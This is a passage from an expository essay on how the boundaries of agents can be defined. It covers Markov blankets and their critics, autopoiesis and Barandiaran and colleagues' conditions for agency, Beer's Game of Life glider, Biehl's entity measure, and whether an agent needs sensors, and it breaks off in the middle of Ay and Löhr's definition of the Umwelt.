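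A system can also lower *F* by acting. Suppose its internal model gives a "warm" reading a probability of 95 percent. A "cold" reading then has a surprisal of 4.3 bits and a "warm" one 0.07 bits. In this scheme, the expectation of warmth functions as a goal, because turning on the heater reduces future surprisal.

The claim concerns how a system may be described and doesn't require the system to calculate anything. Possati (2026), in *Design, Cups, and Blankets*, calls the principle a descriptive equivalence, an "as-if" formulation that puts physical dynamics in the language of inference. Some supporters have gone further. Kirchhoff and others, in a 2018 paper quoted by Bruineberg and colleagues, say that any system with a Markov blanket can be thought of as a rudimentary agent that gathers evidence for its own existence.

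By this standard, a great many things are agents. *Understanding agency through Markov blankets* gives the example of a rock, which has a reasonably clear boundary that lasts much longer than any animal's. A supporter can accept this example, since Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, present the free energy principle as a mathematical theory of everything that persists, living or not. But if rocks also have this kind of boundary, it can at most show where an agent ends, and something else must first show that there is an agent.

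### A boundary that leaks

Real boundaries leak, and an all-or-nothing definition would leave almost nothing with a blanket. Andrew Critch, who wants a definition he can use in work on AI safety, measures the leaks. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a* he divides the full state of the world at each moment into an environment *E*, a passive boundary *P* (roughly, what the system perceives), an active boundary *A* (roughly, what it does) and an interior *V*, which he calls the viscera. With a prime for the next moment, the two leaks are:

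- infiltration: I(*V*′,*A*′ ; *E* | *V*,*A*,*P*)
- exfiltration: I(*P*′,*E*′ ; *V* | *A*,*P*,*E*)

Infiltration is the information the environment gives about the system's next interior state and next action, beyond what the system's present state already gives. Exfiltration is the same quantity in the other direction. Critch combines the values over time, for instance by averaging them or taking the largest. If infiltration and exfiltration are both zero, the boundary is perfect. The 0.06 bits in the leaky thermostat are a small amount of infiltration. Eating a psychedelic mushroom would also be infiltration, unless the gut wall counts as part of the passive boundary.

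Critch calls his boundary an approximate directed Markov blanket because the two measures run in opposite directions. The direction comes from time and from which variables are assigned to *A* and *P*, so it avoids the ambiguity of the coin and the thermostat.

A living system in Critch's sense must have low leakage, and its interior and boundary must implement a decision rule, which is a function from (*V*,*A*,*P*) to the next *V* and *A*. The resulting decisions must preserve the boundary and the rule itself. Such a rule can describe a system perfectly only if infiltration is zero, since the environment isn't one of its inputs. Critch doesn't require the decisions to be good, and he rejects the idea that organisms minimise free energy, partly because many settle for what is good enough. He also allows for boundaries that open by choice, as when two paramecia exchange DNA. Material crosses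 both boundaries, but neither paramecium has violated the other's if each opened its own according to its decision rule.

This definition measures leakage across a proposed boundary but doesn't find the boundary, because Critch assumes the division into *V*, *A*, *P* and *E* at the start. Choosing the division with the least leakage could put the whole world inside, since an empty environment allows no infiltration. Critch also sets no threshold for how much leakage is too much.

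### The patient, the doctor and the hammer

Bruineberg and colleagues object that Friston and his followers have turned a modelling tool into a physical thing. They call the statistical construct a Pearl blanket and the supposed physical boundary a Friston blanket. A Pearl blanket is a property of a diagram, and it depends heavily on how somebody draws that diagram. For his simulated soup, Friston built the network from the electrochemical influences and left out the mechanical forces, although both act on the particles. He also decided beforehand how many nodes would count as internal.

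The main example is the knee-jerk reflex. A doctor's intention leads to a hammer blow, and a patient's intention leads to a command from the patient's cortex. Both the blow and the command affect motor neurons in the spinal cord, which make the leg kick. Somebody else could also move the leg by kicking it.

If the patient's cortical command is the internal state, its child is the activity of the spinal neurons. The doctor's hammer blow is another parent of that activity, so the blanket around the command includes it. Choosing the spinal neurons as the internal state doesn't solve the problem. Another person's kick then enters the blanket as a co-parent of the leg movement, and the hammer blow and the patient's own cortical command both become parents of the internal state, so they count equally as "sensory" states.

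A defender of Friston could object that the network is too coarse, since the hammer really strikes a tendon, which stretches a muscle, which sends a signal to the spine. Bruineberg and colleagues reply that one can always insert a closer cause, down to the chemicals at the last synapse, and that each insertion moves the blanket. On their account, users of the formalism can either keep the blanket as a tool, which has few philosophical consequences, or add premises about which variables are the real ones. In the second case, the conclusion about where the agent ends rests on those premises and not on the mathematics.

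One could answer that every scientific model needs such choices, and that a choice can be reasonable without being forced. Physicists still use temperature, for example, even though they must decide which molecules to average over. This answer seems fair, but accepting it means giving up the claim that the mathematics settles where an agent ends. Beck and Ramstead come close to conceding this. Ramstead co-wrote a 2018 passage, quoted by Bruineberg and colleagues, that likens a Markov blanket to the surface of a cell. He and Beck now write that a blanket "merely indicates a possible partitioning of the system into two interacting subsystems", and that a good label has no metaphysical significance but helps with prediction and compression.

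### Snapshots and histories

Other critics dispute the mathematics. In earlier formulations, Friston looked for the blanket in a system's steady state, the long-run probabilities of finding the system in each condition. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2021) and Aguilera and colleagues (2022) questioned whether the systems he wanted to describe have the blankets he assumed. According to Beck and Ramstead, the dispute led to an explicit acknowledgement that the steady-state version applies only to things that interact weakly or sparsely with their environment. That would exclude most animals. In *Recurrent, nonequilibrium systems and the Markov blanket assumption*, Aguilera and Buckley (2022) trace the problem to intuitions from networks that have no loops and do not include time, whereas an animal and its surroundings form a loop.

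A test of independence that uses only the boundary's present state can fail to separate two things that have no direct contact. For example, the boundary could be a coin that is tossed every second, with the inside and the outside each copying its previous result. The two sides always match, so they share 1 bit of information, but the coin's current face carries no information about either. Conditioning on the full record of tosses does make the two sides independent, because the record determines both.

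Defenders reply by defining the blanket over histories. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) requires internal and external states to be independent given the whole path of sensory and active states. Beck and Ramstead also use paths, and write that this version guarantees that blankets exist.

The guarantee needs a condition that their general equations don't include. Those equations let the inside and the outside drive the same boundary variable. Suppose part of the boundary registers only whether the inside and the outside match. Given that record, the two sides are dependent, just as knowing that two coins match lets you infer one from the other. Knowing the boundary's complete history doesn't remove this dependence. The independence does hold if the noise on each variable is independent and each part of the boundary takes input from only one side, though it may also take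 input from other parts of the boundary. Friston's split into sensory and active states meets the second requirement. So the reply works for systems that already have something like separate sensors and actuators, but an observer hoped to discover that separation.

Histories also demand more data than snapshots do. Nobody can read a blanket over paths off a single photograph of the soup.

### Too many blankets, and blankets that move

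A cell constantly replaces the molecules of its membrane, so if its blanket is a fixed set of molecules, the cell soon loses it but goes on living. Critics have made the same point with flames, which burn through their material and leave it behind. Beck and Ramstead reply that a blanket need not be tied to particular matter. When a flame travels along a fuse, the boundary is wherever the burned part meets the unburned part, and it persists even though different bits of fuse form it from moment to moment.

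The reply removes one difficulty but worsens another, which is that there are too many blankets. Every element of a connected system has a blanket at every moment, made up of its neighbours just before, just after and alongside. Any stretch of unlit fuse has one too. If blankets may also move, there are far more of them, and hardly any surround something that a person would call an object. Beck and Ramstead accept this and add a principle from outside the theory, which is to prefer the blankets that give the simplest description of how the whole system behaves.

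Philosophers drew opposite conclusions from this abundance before anyone had an algorithm for dealing with it. Jakob Hohwy argued that the blanket seals the mind off, so that the internal states are the agent and everything beyond the blanket is a hidden cause the agent has to infer. On his view, if the blanket breaks down, the agent disappears. This gave him an argument against the view that thinking can extend into the body and tools such as notebooks.

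Andy Clark, in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket*, replied that the blanket of a biological agent "picks out neither a unique nor a stationary boundary". When a blind person picks up a stick, for example, their boundary might move from the hand to the tip of the stick. Clark takes this as support for the view Hohwy opposed, that agents have several boundaries and that these shift.

Clark is right about the mathematics. Hohwy needs one privileged blanket, but the definition allows many and doesn't single one out. This also weakens Clark's positive case. There is a blanket around a person and a notebook, but there is also one around the person and the table, so finding the first is no evidence that the notebook is part of the person's mind. Menary and Gillett (2022) conclude in *Markov blankets do not demarcate the boundaries of the mind* that neither Pearl's kind of blanket nor Friston's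 is enough to settle the debate.

### A grasshopper that may hop either way

Abram Demski's *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* (2023) presents a simple argument that he credits to his colleague Sam Eisenstat. Demski had Critch mainly in mind. The argument starts from a purely physical model of the world, whose variables describe small regions of space at each moment. In this model, a Markov blanket is a fixed set of these variables.

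*Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski* illustrates the problem with a grasshopper that will hop left or right depending on what it senses. The model has to cover both possibilities. If the blanket encloses both landing places, it also encloses empty air, because the grasshopper will land in only one of them. If it encloses neither, it no longer contains the grasshopper after the jump. No fixed set of regions contains all of the grasshopper and nothing else. A rock that stays put doesn't raise this difficulty, but almost any agent does, because it moves in response to what it senses.

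Demski argues that the observer can't wait to see where the grasshopper goes and then draw the blanket there, because a blanket is a fact about probabilities before anyone knows the values of the variables. Someone who knows all the values has no uncertainty left, so every set of variables is trivially a blanket. The observer could instead build the model with a variable for "the grasshopper, wherever it is", but whoever can do that has already found the grasshopper and no longer needs a blanket to locate it.

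John Wentworth, who treats such boundaries as a kind of abstraction, answered that Demski defined blankets too narrowly by assuming that a blanket must be a set of nodes that cuts the original graph. Wentworth allows any variable that one can calculate from the model, as long as the two sides are independent given its value. The temperature of the grasshopper's skin is such a variable. It depends on many regions of space, because the skin may be in any of them, but it has a single well-defined value in every possible future.

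Wentworth himself then raised the objection that choosing the right calculated variable presumably requires already knowing where the agent is, so the simplest version of the proposal still lacks an account of the agent's location. Demski thought this conceded too much. He replied that one can know that skin temperature, the light on the skin and so on together form a blanket without knowing where the skin is.

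Demski marked the post "no longer endorsed" and pointed readers to Wentworth's comment. A later note in *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* narrows this retraction, attributing the problem to an unnecessary assumption that the blanket must relate neatly to a causal model. The argument still works against any version of the blanket approach that keeps this assumption, but it is unclear whether Critch's does. A commenter pointed out that Critch lets the boundary depend on the state of the world, so it can follow a moving system, and Demski suspected that this amounts to Wentworth's answer.

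According to Demski, Eisenstat was somewhat satisfied by Wentworth's answer but saw further questions. Giving up the link to a causal model makes it harder to divide the boundary into inputs and outputs, as Critch wants to do, because those words describe the direction of causes. A variable calculated from the positions of a million particles has no causal arrows of its own. One commenter suggested building a coarser causal model on top of the physical one, in which every intervention on the coarse variables corresponds to interventions on the particles. Nobody in the discussion worked this out for an agent.

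The wider definition also admits too many variables. A variable that records the complete state of the environment screens off the inside from the outside, since nothing about the environment is left to learn. It meets Wentworth's condition but is useless as a boundary. The definition therefore needs a rule for which calculated variables qualify.

### Programs that look for blankets

Many algorithms that find Markov blankets in data do not address this problem, because a person chooses where they start. *High-Order Markov Blanket Discovery via a k-Order Relaxation of the Faithfulness Assumption* (2026) describes one that takes a target variable as input, collects every variable that might belong to its blanket, and then removes the redundant ones. *Beyond Stationarity in Time Series* (2026) uses blankets to detect when the causal structure behind a series of measurements changes. In a simulation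 with 15 variables and 2,000 time steps, three of its blanket-based methods assigned at most 0.1 percent of the steps to the wrong period. Both papers use Pearl blankets, and none of their methods picks out an agent.

Beck and Ramstead's algorithm isn't given a target object to find. It labels each of many small elements as object, boundary or environment at every moment. An element's label can change over time, but it can't go from environment to object without first being boundary. Elements that share a label follow a few large-scale variables, and the environment's variables can't directly influence the object's. The algorithm alternates between adjusting the labels and adjusting the variables until the fit stops improving. Beck and Ramstead ran it at least ten times on each problem and kept the result with the best score, which rewards a close fit and penalises complexity. The method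 is approximate because finding blankets exactly is computationally intractable for large systems.

They tested the new algorithm on four simulations, including Newton's cradle, the desk toy in which a swinging ball strikes a row of hanging balls and knocks out the one at the far end. An older method that looks for a static blanket always found an object centred on the middle ball, whatever the balls were doing. The new algorithm gave two answers most often. In the more common one, the moving balls were the object, the still balls were the environment, and the boundary appeared only briefly, around collisions. In the other, the still balls were the boundary between a moving ball labelled as the object and a moving ball on the other side labelled as the environment. Both answers correspond to ways in which people see the toy, but they place the boundary differently in the same data.

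The burning fuse example was meant to answer critics who had brought up flames. After training on 200 simulated fires, the program labelled the flame as the object and the edges of the burning zone as its boundary. When a flame went out, the program no longer labelled any object. In some runs it labelled the burned stretch behind the flame as the object instead, but those runs scored worse. The variable that best tracked the flame's position belonged to the environment, not the flame.

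In the third test, a single point followed a chaotic path around two lobes. The program labeled it "object" near one lobe and "environment" near the other, which looks more like a change in the point's state than a boundary between two things. The last test used a cell-like cluster of simulated particles. Beck and Ramstead allowed for up to eleven objects, and the program used five, including a simple membrane, a more complex one and a tight nucleus. Eight particles between the nucleus and the membrane kept changing their assignment.

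These results show that a program can find a moving boundary without a person drawing it first, which is more than the critics of static blankets expected. A person still makes smaller choices, such as the number of possible objects and the number of variables for each. Beck and Ramstead warn that their version can't be relied on for prediction, because it treats nonlinear behaviour as noise and loses track of the labels when observations stop. None of the four systems tested is an animal in its habitat or pursues a goal in any obvious way, and only the cell-like cluster resembles an organism.

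Possati altered the algorithm to also account for what an object is for. He simulated cups as columns of 30 points, each with temperatures, heat flow and wall thickness, and added penalties for boundaries that failed a list of requirements. In one test, all the points behaved almost identically, so the data gave no basis for choosing one boundary over another. The program assigned 6 points to the boundary in all five runs when given the requirements for an espresso cup, and 3 when given those for a travel mug. In another test, he kept the data fixed and raised the desired outer temperature in steps. The boundary contained 2 points for every target up to 76 degrees and 11 points at 80.

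Given the penalties, requirements decide the answer, as expected, when the data favour no boundary, and Possati offers the simulations as an illustration of the theory's consistency, not as empirical validation. The jump is more informative because those data favoured one boundary over the others, though only moderately. According to Possati, no list of requirements can move the boundary if the data separate the points strongly enough.

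## Can a system set its own boundary, without an observer drawing it?

A Markov blanket, which an observer finds in data, describes a boundary but doesn't explain what maintains it. A living cell has a membrane because it keeps making one. In the early 1970s, the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela built a theory of life on this fact. They called the process autopoiesis, from the Greek for self-production.

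A cell's membrane and the chemical reactions inside it maintain each other. The cell takes in nutrients, and its enzymes turn them into fats, proteins and more enzymes. Some of the fats and proteins assemble into a membrane, which holds the enzymes close enough together to keep reacting. If the membrane bursts, the enzymes drift apart and the reactions stop. If the reactions stop first, the membrane decays because nothing repairs it. *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* (Beer, 2014) compares a cell to a pressure vessel whose gas reacts with the walls in a way that keeps the walls intact.

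Maturana and Varela distinguish a system's organisation from its structure. Its organisation is the relations between parts that make it the kind of thing it is, and its structure is the actual parts it currently has. A cell that replaces every molecule in its membrane changes its structure but keeps its organisation. It remains the same cell as long as the loop continues, so this account avoids the problem that molecular turnover posed for fixed Markov blankets.

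### A membrane and a closed network

Steve Battle distinguishes structural closure, a maintained physical boundary such as a membrane, from organisational closure, a network of production processes that depend on one another in a loop. He points out that an explosion is also a chemical reaction that feeds itself, but it lacks a maintained boundary and isn't alive. A soap bubble has a boundary but doesn't produce the soap it is made of.

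Many later writers from the enactive school, which explains minds through the activity of living bodies, emphasize the network. *The Problem of Meaning* (Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese, 2022) defines a network as operationally closed if each process in it enables at least one other and depends on at least one other. The network is precarious if its processes would break down without that support. "Closed" refers only to the dependence between processes, and matter and energy still flow through the system. A plant needs sunlight, but the sun doesn't need the plant, so the sun falls outside the plant's network.

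The membrane and the edge of the network can be in different places. A fungus releases enzymes that digest food in the soil around it. These enzymes are outside its membranes, but the fungus makes them and lives on what they digest, so their activity seems to belong to the network. Conversely, a speck of plastic inside a cell's membrane plays no part in the network.

### Three conditions for an agent

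In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) use the closed network to define an agent. They review earlier definitions, including those of Russell and Norvig and of Franklin and Graesser, and object that most rely on sensing, acting or goals without explaining these terms. For example, we can call a thermometer the thermostat's sensor only if we already know what belongs to the thermostat. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore begin with the system itself and set three conditions.

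The individuality condition proposed by Barandiaran and colleagues requires a system to distinguish itself from its surroundings. A table, a pen and a lamp form a "workplace" only because somebody uses them together. If every individual needed an observer to mark it off, the observer, who is also an individual, would need a second observer, and so on. Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that an agent must define its own identity.

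Interactional asymmetry means that the system is an active source of what happens between it and its environment. They considered measuring this by energy, but a gliding bird acts while the wind does most of the work. Statistical influence doesn't capture it either. Someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it undergo almost the same motion, apart from a split second at the top. So they chose a weaker idea, modulation, and wrote it as three equations:

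- d*S*/d*t* = *F*(*S*,*E*)
- d*E*/d*t* = *G*(*S*,*E*)
- Δ*p* = *H*(*S*)

Here *S* is the state of the agent, *E* is the state of the environment, and *p* stands for some of the conditions under which they interact. The equations for *S* and *E* have the same form, but the equation for *p* is one-sided and applies only at certain times. When the diver pushes off, the muscles change *p* from standing on rock to falling freely, and gravity then pulls the diver down.

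The normativity condition requires the interaction to go well or badly by a standard that comes from the system itself. A planet can't fail to follow the law of gravity, but a cell can fail to keep itself going. Barandiaran and colleagues apply the conditions to five cases:

| Case | Individual? | Source of the interaction? | Meets its own norm? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
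| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if it benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The bacterium qualifies because its metabolism affects how it swims, and swimming brings it the food that keeps its metabolism going. A candle flame arguably meets the individuality condition too, since its heat vaporises the wax that feeds it, but it doesn't adjust how it uses the wax when the supply runs low.

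### Better and worse, short of death

Under autopoiesis alone, a cell that is still producing itself counts as intact whether it is well fed or minutes from starvation, so the theory cannot account for its situation getting worse. Ezequiel Di Paolo added adaptivity in 2005 to fill this gap. An adaptive system distinguishes trends that lead towards the limits of its survival from those that lead away, and acts to reverse the dangerous ones. For example, a bacterium short of sugar can change how it swims before it starves.

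In a passage that Barandiaran and colleagues quote, Di Paolo describes an action as starting with "the sensing of a negative tendency" and ending when the response switches off. So the theory does require sensing after all, although a system could meet this requirement by registering only its own condition.

### The glider

Randall Beer has studied a pattern simple enough for him to map its whole loop. The pattern occurs in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each ON or OFF and all update together. An ON cell stays ON if two or three of its eight neighbours are ON. An OFF cell turns ON if exactly three of its neighbours are ON. Every other cell is OFF at the next step.

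A glider has five ON cells. One version has three in a row, one directly above the right-hand end of the row, and one diagonally up and to the left of that one. At each update, two of the five go OFF and two other cells come ON. After four updates, the original shape reappears one cell further along a diagonal.

Beer counts the 17 OFF cells that touch these five as part of the glider. In the version just described, the cell above the right-hand end of the row has three ON neighbours, so it stays ON. If the OFF cell to its right were ON, the first cell would have four ON neighbours and go OFF. The ON and OFF cells determine one another's next states, and the OFF cells form a boundary around the pattern, rather like a membrane.

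Another 24 cells surround the glider, with about 16.8 million possible combinations of ON and OFF. Beer tested all of them on both of the glider's basic shapes, which he calls the wedge and the rocket, with the rest of the grid empty. The glider was destroyed in 99.57 percent of cases as a wedge and 99.87 percent as a rocket. The outcome depends on exactly which cells are ON. In the version above, a lone ON cell two squares above the topmost ON cell vanishes at the next update and leaves the glider unharmed. A lone ON cell one square up and two squares to the right of the topmost cell destroys the glider, because it gives an OFF cell in the boundary a third ON neighbour, which turns that boundary cell ON.

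A glider survives tens of thousands of arrangements of the surrounding cells, and any other arrangement destroys it. The disturbances it survives fall into only six classies according to their effect. In two classes, the glider carries on exactly as it would in an empty grid. In the other four, it jumps to a different point in its cycle or sets off along a different diagonal. The effect also depends on the glider's state when the disturbance arrives. Following Maturana and Varela, Beer calls the whole set of survivable interactions the glider's cognitive domain, though he notes that this use of "cognitive" is controversial. In *Bittorio revisited*, Beer (2019) also worked out the environment's responses for small grids and combined them with the glider's responses to derive every possible life of a glider.

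Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul, in *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, started instead from the network of processes. Each process is a local rule that turns a cell ON or OFF or leaves it unchanged. The glider's organisation contains 352 processes, joined by 5,912 links. Beer and colleagues treated 32 of the processes as waste that the glider sheds, because they enable no further processes, and left them out of the closed network. From the processes and their links, they reconstructed the glider's shapes and the same six classes of survivable disturbance. In this toy case, the boundary and the limits of survival follow from the organisation, so nobody has to add them.

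They also allowed the next ring of cells outwards to vary. Of all the configurations with a glider in the middle, only about 0.13 percent still have one after the next update. Cells in that outer ring affect whether the glider survives, but the glider can't register them until they have affected nearer cells. Beer and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt accounts of adaptivity which suggest that a system has to sense the limits of its own survival. Earlier simulations by Beer's group support this doubt, because the agents stayed alive by responding to something that merely correlated with danger.

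The glider is a better model of self-production than of agency. It reacts to its neighbours but does nothing to steer away from fatal ones, so by Di Paolo's standard it presumably isn't adaptive. Beer's *An Investigation into the Origin of Autopoiesis* reports that in simulations of random grids, almost all the gliders present at the start were destroyed at the first update. In *Resilient Life*, Cika, Cohen and colleagues disturbed a large number of self-maintaining patterns in the Game of Life and found that resilience was rare.

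### Patterns without a given interface

Beer began with a pattern that people had already noticed and named, whereas Martin Biehl wanted a general rule for finding such patterns before defining their actions and perceptions. The standard approach of splitting the grid into two interacting machines, the glider and everything else, fails for two reasons that Biehl gives in *Gliders and similar phenomena in (categorical) systems theory*. First, the split would have to appear and disappear with the glider. Second, a single state of the grid can contain a glider and, further along the diagonal, another glider exactly where the first will be 17 steps later, so the grid's present state doesn't determine which one a function for "the state of the glider" should describe. The calculated variables that Wentworth suggested for Markov blankets would therefore have to depend on the grid's history as well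 as its present state.

In his thesis, Biehl evaluates patterns across space and time at once. A pattern here is a particular set of values at particular places and moments, so it can move. It counts as an entity if every part of it makes every other part more probable. The thought behind this is that half an organism is much rarer than a whole one. To measure it, he divides the pattern into parts and calculates

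log₂ [ Pr(whole pattern) / (Pr(part 1) × Pr(part 2) × …) ]

He then takes the lowest value over all the ways of dividing the pattern. If that value is positive, the pattern holds together however one divides it.

In the earlier example, a second coin matches a fair coin nine times in ten. Two heads have a probability of 0.45, while the separate probabilities multiply to 0.25, so the pattern "two heads" scores about 0.85 bits. A head beside a tail scores −2.3 bits. Biehl's measure scores each outcome separately, whereas the mutual information of 0.53 bits is the average over all four outcomes. If an unrelated third coin also shows heads, separating it from the pair gives a score of exactly zero, so the three heads are not an entity, although the pair is.

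Biehl compares possible histories to define action and perception without an interface that separates actions from observations. An entity acts at a given moment if, in another possible history, an entity with exactly the same surroundings at that moment continues differently. The surroundings alone can't explain the difference. For perception, he considers entities that have been identical up to a given moment and groups their possible surroundings by how the entity then continues. Surroundings with the same effect count as the same perception. This extends Beer's classes of disturbance to worlds that involve chance. For a system with a given interface, both definitions agree with existing ones.

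Biehl illustrated the scheme on systems of only two variables, and he says the calculation is infeasible for large systems without serious approximation. He acknowledges that soap bubbles also qualify as entities. He leaves goals out, so the scheme can find candidates for agency but can't pick out the agents among them.

### A boundary that grows and shrinks

In *Agency and Integrated Information in a Minimal Sensorimotor Model*, Aguilera, Alquézar and Bedia accept much of Barandiaran and colleagues' account but reject its order, which is to establish the individual first and then examine how it regulates its interaction with the environment. They argue that in the most interesting cases the boundary shifts during the interaction, so neither step can come first.

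The measure comes from integrated information theory, which began as a theory of consciousness. The theory assigns a number, Φ, to each group of interacting parts. Roughly, Φ is how much of the group's power to constrain its own past and future would be lost if the group were cut in two where the cut does the least damage. Under the theory, the causal boundary surrounds the group with the largest Φ.

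The model has three units that each take one of two values: a sensor *S*, a motor *M* and an environment *E*. The environment influences the sensor, which influences the motor, which influences the environment. An extra connection runs from the motor directly to the sensor. Aguilera and colleagues varied the strength of this connection and found only two groups with a Φ above zero: the sensor and motor together, and all three units.

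When the extra connection is strong, the sensor mostly registers the motor and is almost blind to the environment. The boundary then encloses the sensor and motor. When the connection is weak, all three units form one whole, with no separate agent inside it. At a strength of around 1.1, the boundary moves back and forth as the state of the system changes. Aguilera and colleagues interpret this as a sensorimotor loop that opens and closes, which takes in part of the environment and then releases it. Their measure of agency is

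*A* = average of |ΔΦ| − |average of ΔΦ|

where ΔΦ is the Φ of the sensor and motor minus the Φ of the whole system. If ΔΦ is always +0.1, the two terms are equal and *A* is 0. If it alternates between +0.1 and −0.1, *A* is 0.1. So *A* is above zero only when the boundary moves.

They then used simulated evolution to produce agents that had to stay in whichever of two squares was lit, while the light switched between them at random. They repeated this at 36 strengths of connection between agent and environment and calculated *A* for the best 20 agents at each. Most scored zero. The main exception was at a strength of about 1, where most scored above zero. Aguilera and colleagues suggest that the task is possible there but not easy, since the agent has to filter a noisy signal with few resources. They call this speculation and ask for further tests.

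The result shows that a calculation can move a boundary without anyone redrawing it. It is much weaker as a measure of agency, because a creature whose boundary never moved would score zero no matter how skilfully it behaved. Most of the agents that were best at finding the light did score zero.

### Does the observer come back?

According to Beer, Maturana and Varela held that any unity, even a pressure vessel, arises as a distinction that a community of observers makes in language. They then set out to explain those observers as living systems. Barandiaran and colleagues make the stronger claim that an agent is an individual whether or not anyone observes it.

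The regress argument is not enough to support the paper's conclusion. It counts against the view that a thing becomes an individual when someone marks it off, because the first observer could then never have existed. But it leaves open the milder view that the world contains many possible boundaries and a description picks out some of them.

The formal models also depend on the modeller's choices. Beer and colleagues say that a glider has perished if anything disrupts its organisation at all. If they had counted a glider that re-formed immediately as surviving, the limits of its survival would have been different, and they call their result "still partially observer dependent". Barandiaran and colleagues admit that the modeller often chooses what to treat as a condition, *p*, and what to treat as another variable. The asymmetry between agent and environment depends on *p*, so if someone rewrites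 *p* as an ordinary variable, the two may again look alike, as they do in a bare interface. Barandiaran and colleagues reply that not every constraint can be rewritten in this way, but they would still like a more principled test. Biehl's measure depends on the probabilities one assigns to the starting states, and his definitions of action and perception work for any collection of patterns one supplies.

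Self-maintenance at different scales raises a similar problem, since a cell in a person's liver maintains itself and so does the person. Barandiaran and colleagues accept this and expect most natural agents to contain several levels of self-maintenance. They also leave open whether features of the environment that continually depend on the agent are part of it. A beaver maintains its dam, and the dam maintains the pond that protects the beaver, so a strict reading of the closed network seems to make the dam part of the beaver.

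The observer chooses the variables, the scale and what counts as a process, but these choices don't make the boundary arbitrary. Once they are made, which processes depend on which is a matter of fact, and nobody can turn a random block of Game of Life cells into a self-maintaining network by regarding it as one. Given those choices, the system's own activity mostly determines the boundary. Critics who hold that all three conditions depend on a reference frame think even this overstates the system's role.

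### Artefacts, and a device that grew an ear

A thermostat fails the individuality condition because its parts don't decay when separated and it lasts as well in a cold room as in a warm one. Its owner sets its target temperature. Barandiaran and colleagues hold that systems which satisfy only norms imposed from outside shouldn't serve as models of agency, and most robots and programs are systems of this kind.

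The definition doesn't rule out artefacts, because it refers to processes and not to materials or origins. Barandiaran and colleagues say life is sufficient for agency but not necessary. Engineers have found it hard to build machines that physically produce themselves, so Kiverstein and colleagues favour a different route, which Di Paolo first proposed. A robot could acquire habits, which are patterns of sensing and moving that persist only because the robot keeps performing them. Its norms would then come from what keeps those habits going.

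The link between action and self-maintenance is harder to defend, even for animals. A honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies, but the sting helps the colony. A defender could say that the colony is the agent, or that the sting briefly maintains some process in the bee, but both replies seem strained. Barandiaran and colleagues are also unsure about reflexes, which help the organism but may operate independently of the rest of it.

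In the 1950s, the British cyberneticist Gordon Pask built a device that is a more interesting test than a thermostat. He put electrodes into a dish of acidic iron-salt solution and passed current through it. Threads of metal grew between the electrodes, and the acid dissolved them where too little current flowed. Pask supplied more current when the threads' electrical behaviour responded to sound. By his account, after about half a day the threads had formed a structure that vibrated with the sound and could distinguish a tone of about 50 cycles per second from one of about 100. He had not built a microphone into the device or specified which part should respond.

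In *To Evolve an Ear* (1993), Peter Cariani saw in the device a kind of autonomy that ordinary programs lack. A learning program can change how it uses its inputs, but its designer has decided what those inputs register. A system that grows its own sensors also determines which features of the world can affect it. In terms of the standard picture, it adds to its own set of possible observations.

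Pask still decided that sound should bring current, which makes the norm look external. But the threads needed current to keep from dissolving, so success and failure had consequences for the device itself, as they do for a bacterium but not for a thermostat. Whether this was enough to give the device a norm of its own depends on whether it matters who linked sound to current. If it does, a bacterium engineered in a laboratory to need an artificial nutrient would be in the same position as the device.

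## Can something be an agent if it senses nothing?

Before Pask's device grew its ear, sound made no difference to what it did. A heating timer that switches on at six and off at nine is always in that position with respect to the room it heats, and Russell and Norvig's definition excludes it for that reason. An argument for requiring sensors can start from the agent's goal:

1. An agent acts in pursuit of a goal.
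2. Pursuing a goal, as opposed to happening to reach it, means correcting errors. If something pushes the system off course, it acts to get back.
3. A system can correct an error only if something inside it differs according to whether the error has occurred.
4. A part that differs in this way and influences what the system does is a sensor.
5. So every agent has a sensor.

A toy with a weighted base is a difficult case for the claim that correction needs an internal difference. It rights itself when someone pushes it over, yet no part of it detects the tilt. One could reply that the tilt itself is the internal difference, but then a marble that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl has a sensor too. A defender of the claim could instead limit correction to systems that use a supply of energy to oppose a disturbance. That would include the thermostat but exclude the toy and the marble, which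 only settle back into place.

The larger doubts are about whether pursuing a goal really requires correction, and whether the system itself has to do the correcting.

### Two cars

The essay *Feedback is central to agency* supports the link between goals and correction with a comparison of two self-driving cars. If engineers know the start, the destination and the exact route, they can program every turn in advance. This is open-loop control, which uses no sensor readings. It fails as soon as there are other vehicles in unknown positions, and then the car needs sensors. It also leaves small errors uncorrected. If the programmed car sets off one degree out of line, it is almost nine metres to one side after 500 metres.

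According to the essay, an agent is a device whose behaviour depends on the consequences of that behaviour, so that the device and its surroundings move towards a target in a wide variety of environments. The programmed car reaches its target in only one environment. The essay calls the car non-adaptive but treats a thermostat as adaptive.

A fixed sequence of actions can sometimes reach the same target from many starting points, though. A machine that senses nothing and drives left for long enough ends up against the left-hand wall of an empty room wherever it started, because the wall stops it. So this ability doesn't prove that a system senses, and the argument has to rest on the stronger idea that the system itself responds to error.

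Russell and Norvig would dispute even that, since their exception for designers with complete knowledge of the environment would let the programmed car count as an agent. But someone had to survey the route before anyone could program the turns, so the car still depends on its designers' sensing.

### What the world contains for a system

The biologist Jakob von Uexküll used the word *Umwelt* for the part of the world that exists for a given animal through what it senses and does. A person and a bee may be in the same meadow, but the bee perceives only certain aspects of it. *The Umwelt of an Embodied Agent* (Ay and Löhr, 2018) defines this idea exactly.

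They take two possible states of the world, *w* and *w*′, and a sequence of actions fixed in advance. For each starting state, they work out the probability of every sequence of sensor readings that could follow. The two states count as one for the agent if these probabilities are equal whatever the actions:

*w* ~ *w*′ if Pr(readings | start at *w*, actions *a*) = Pr(readings | start at *w*′, actions *a*) for every action sequence *a*

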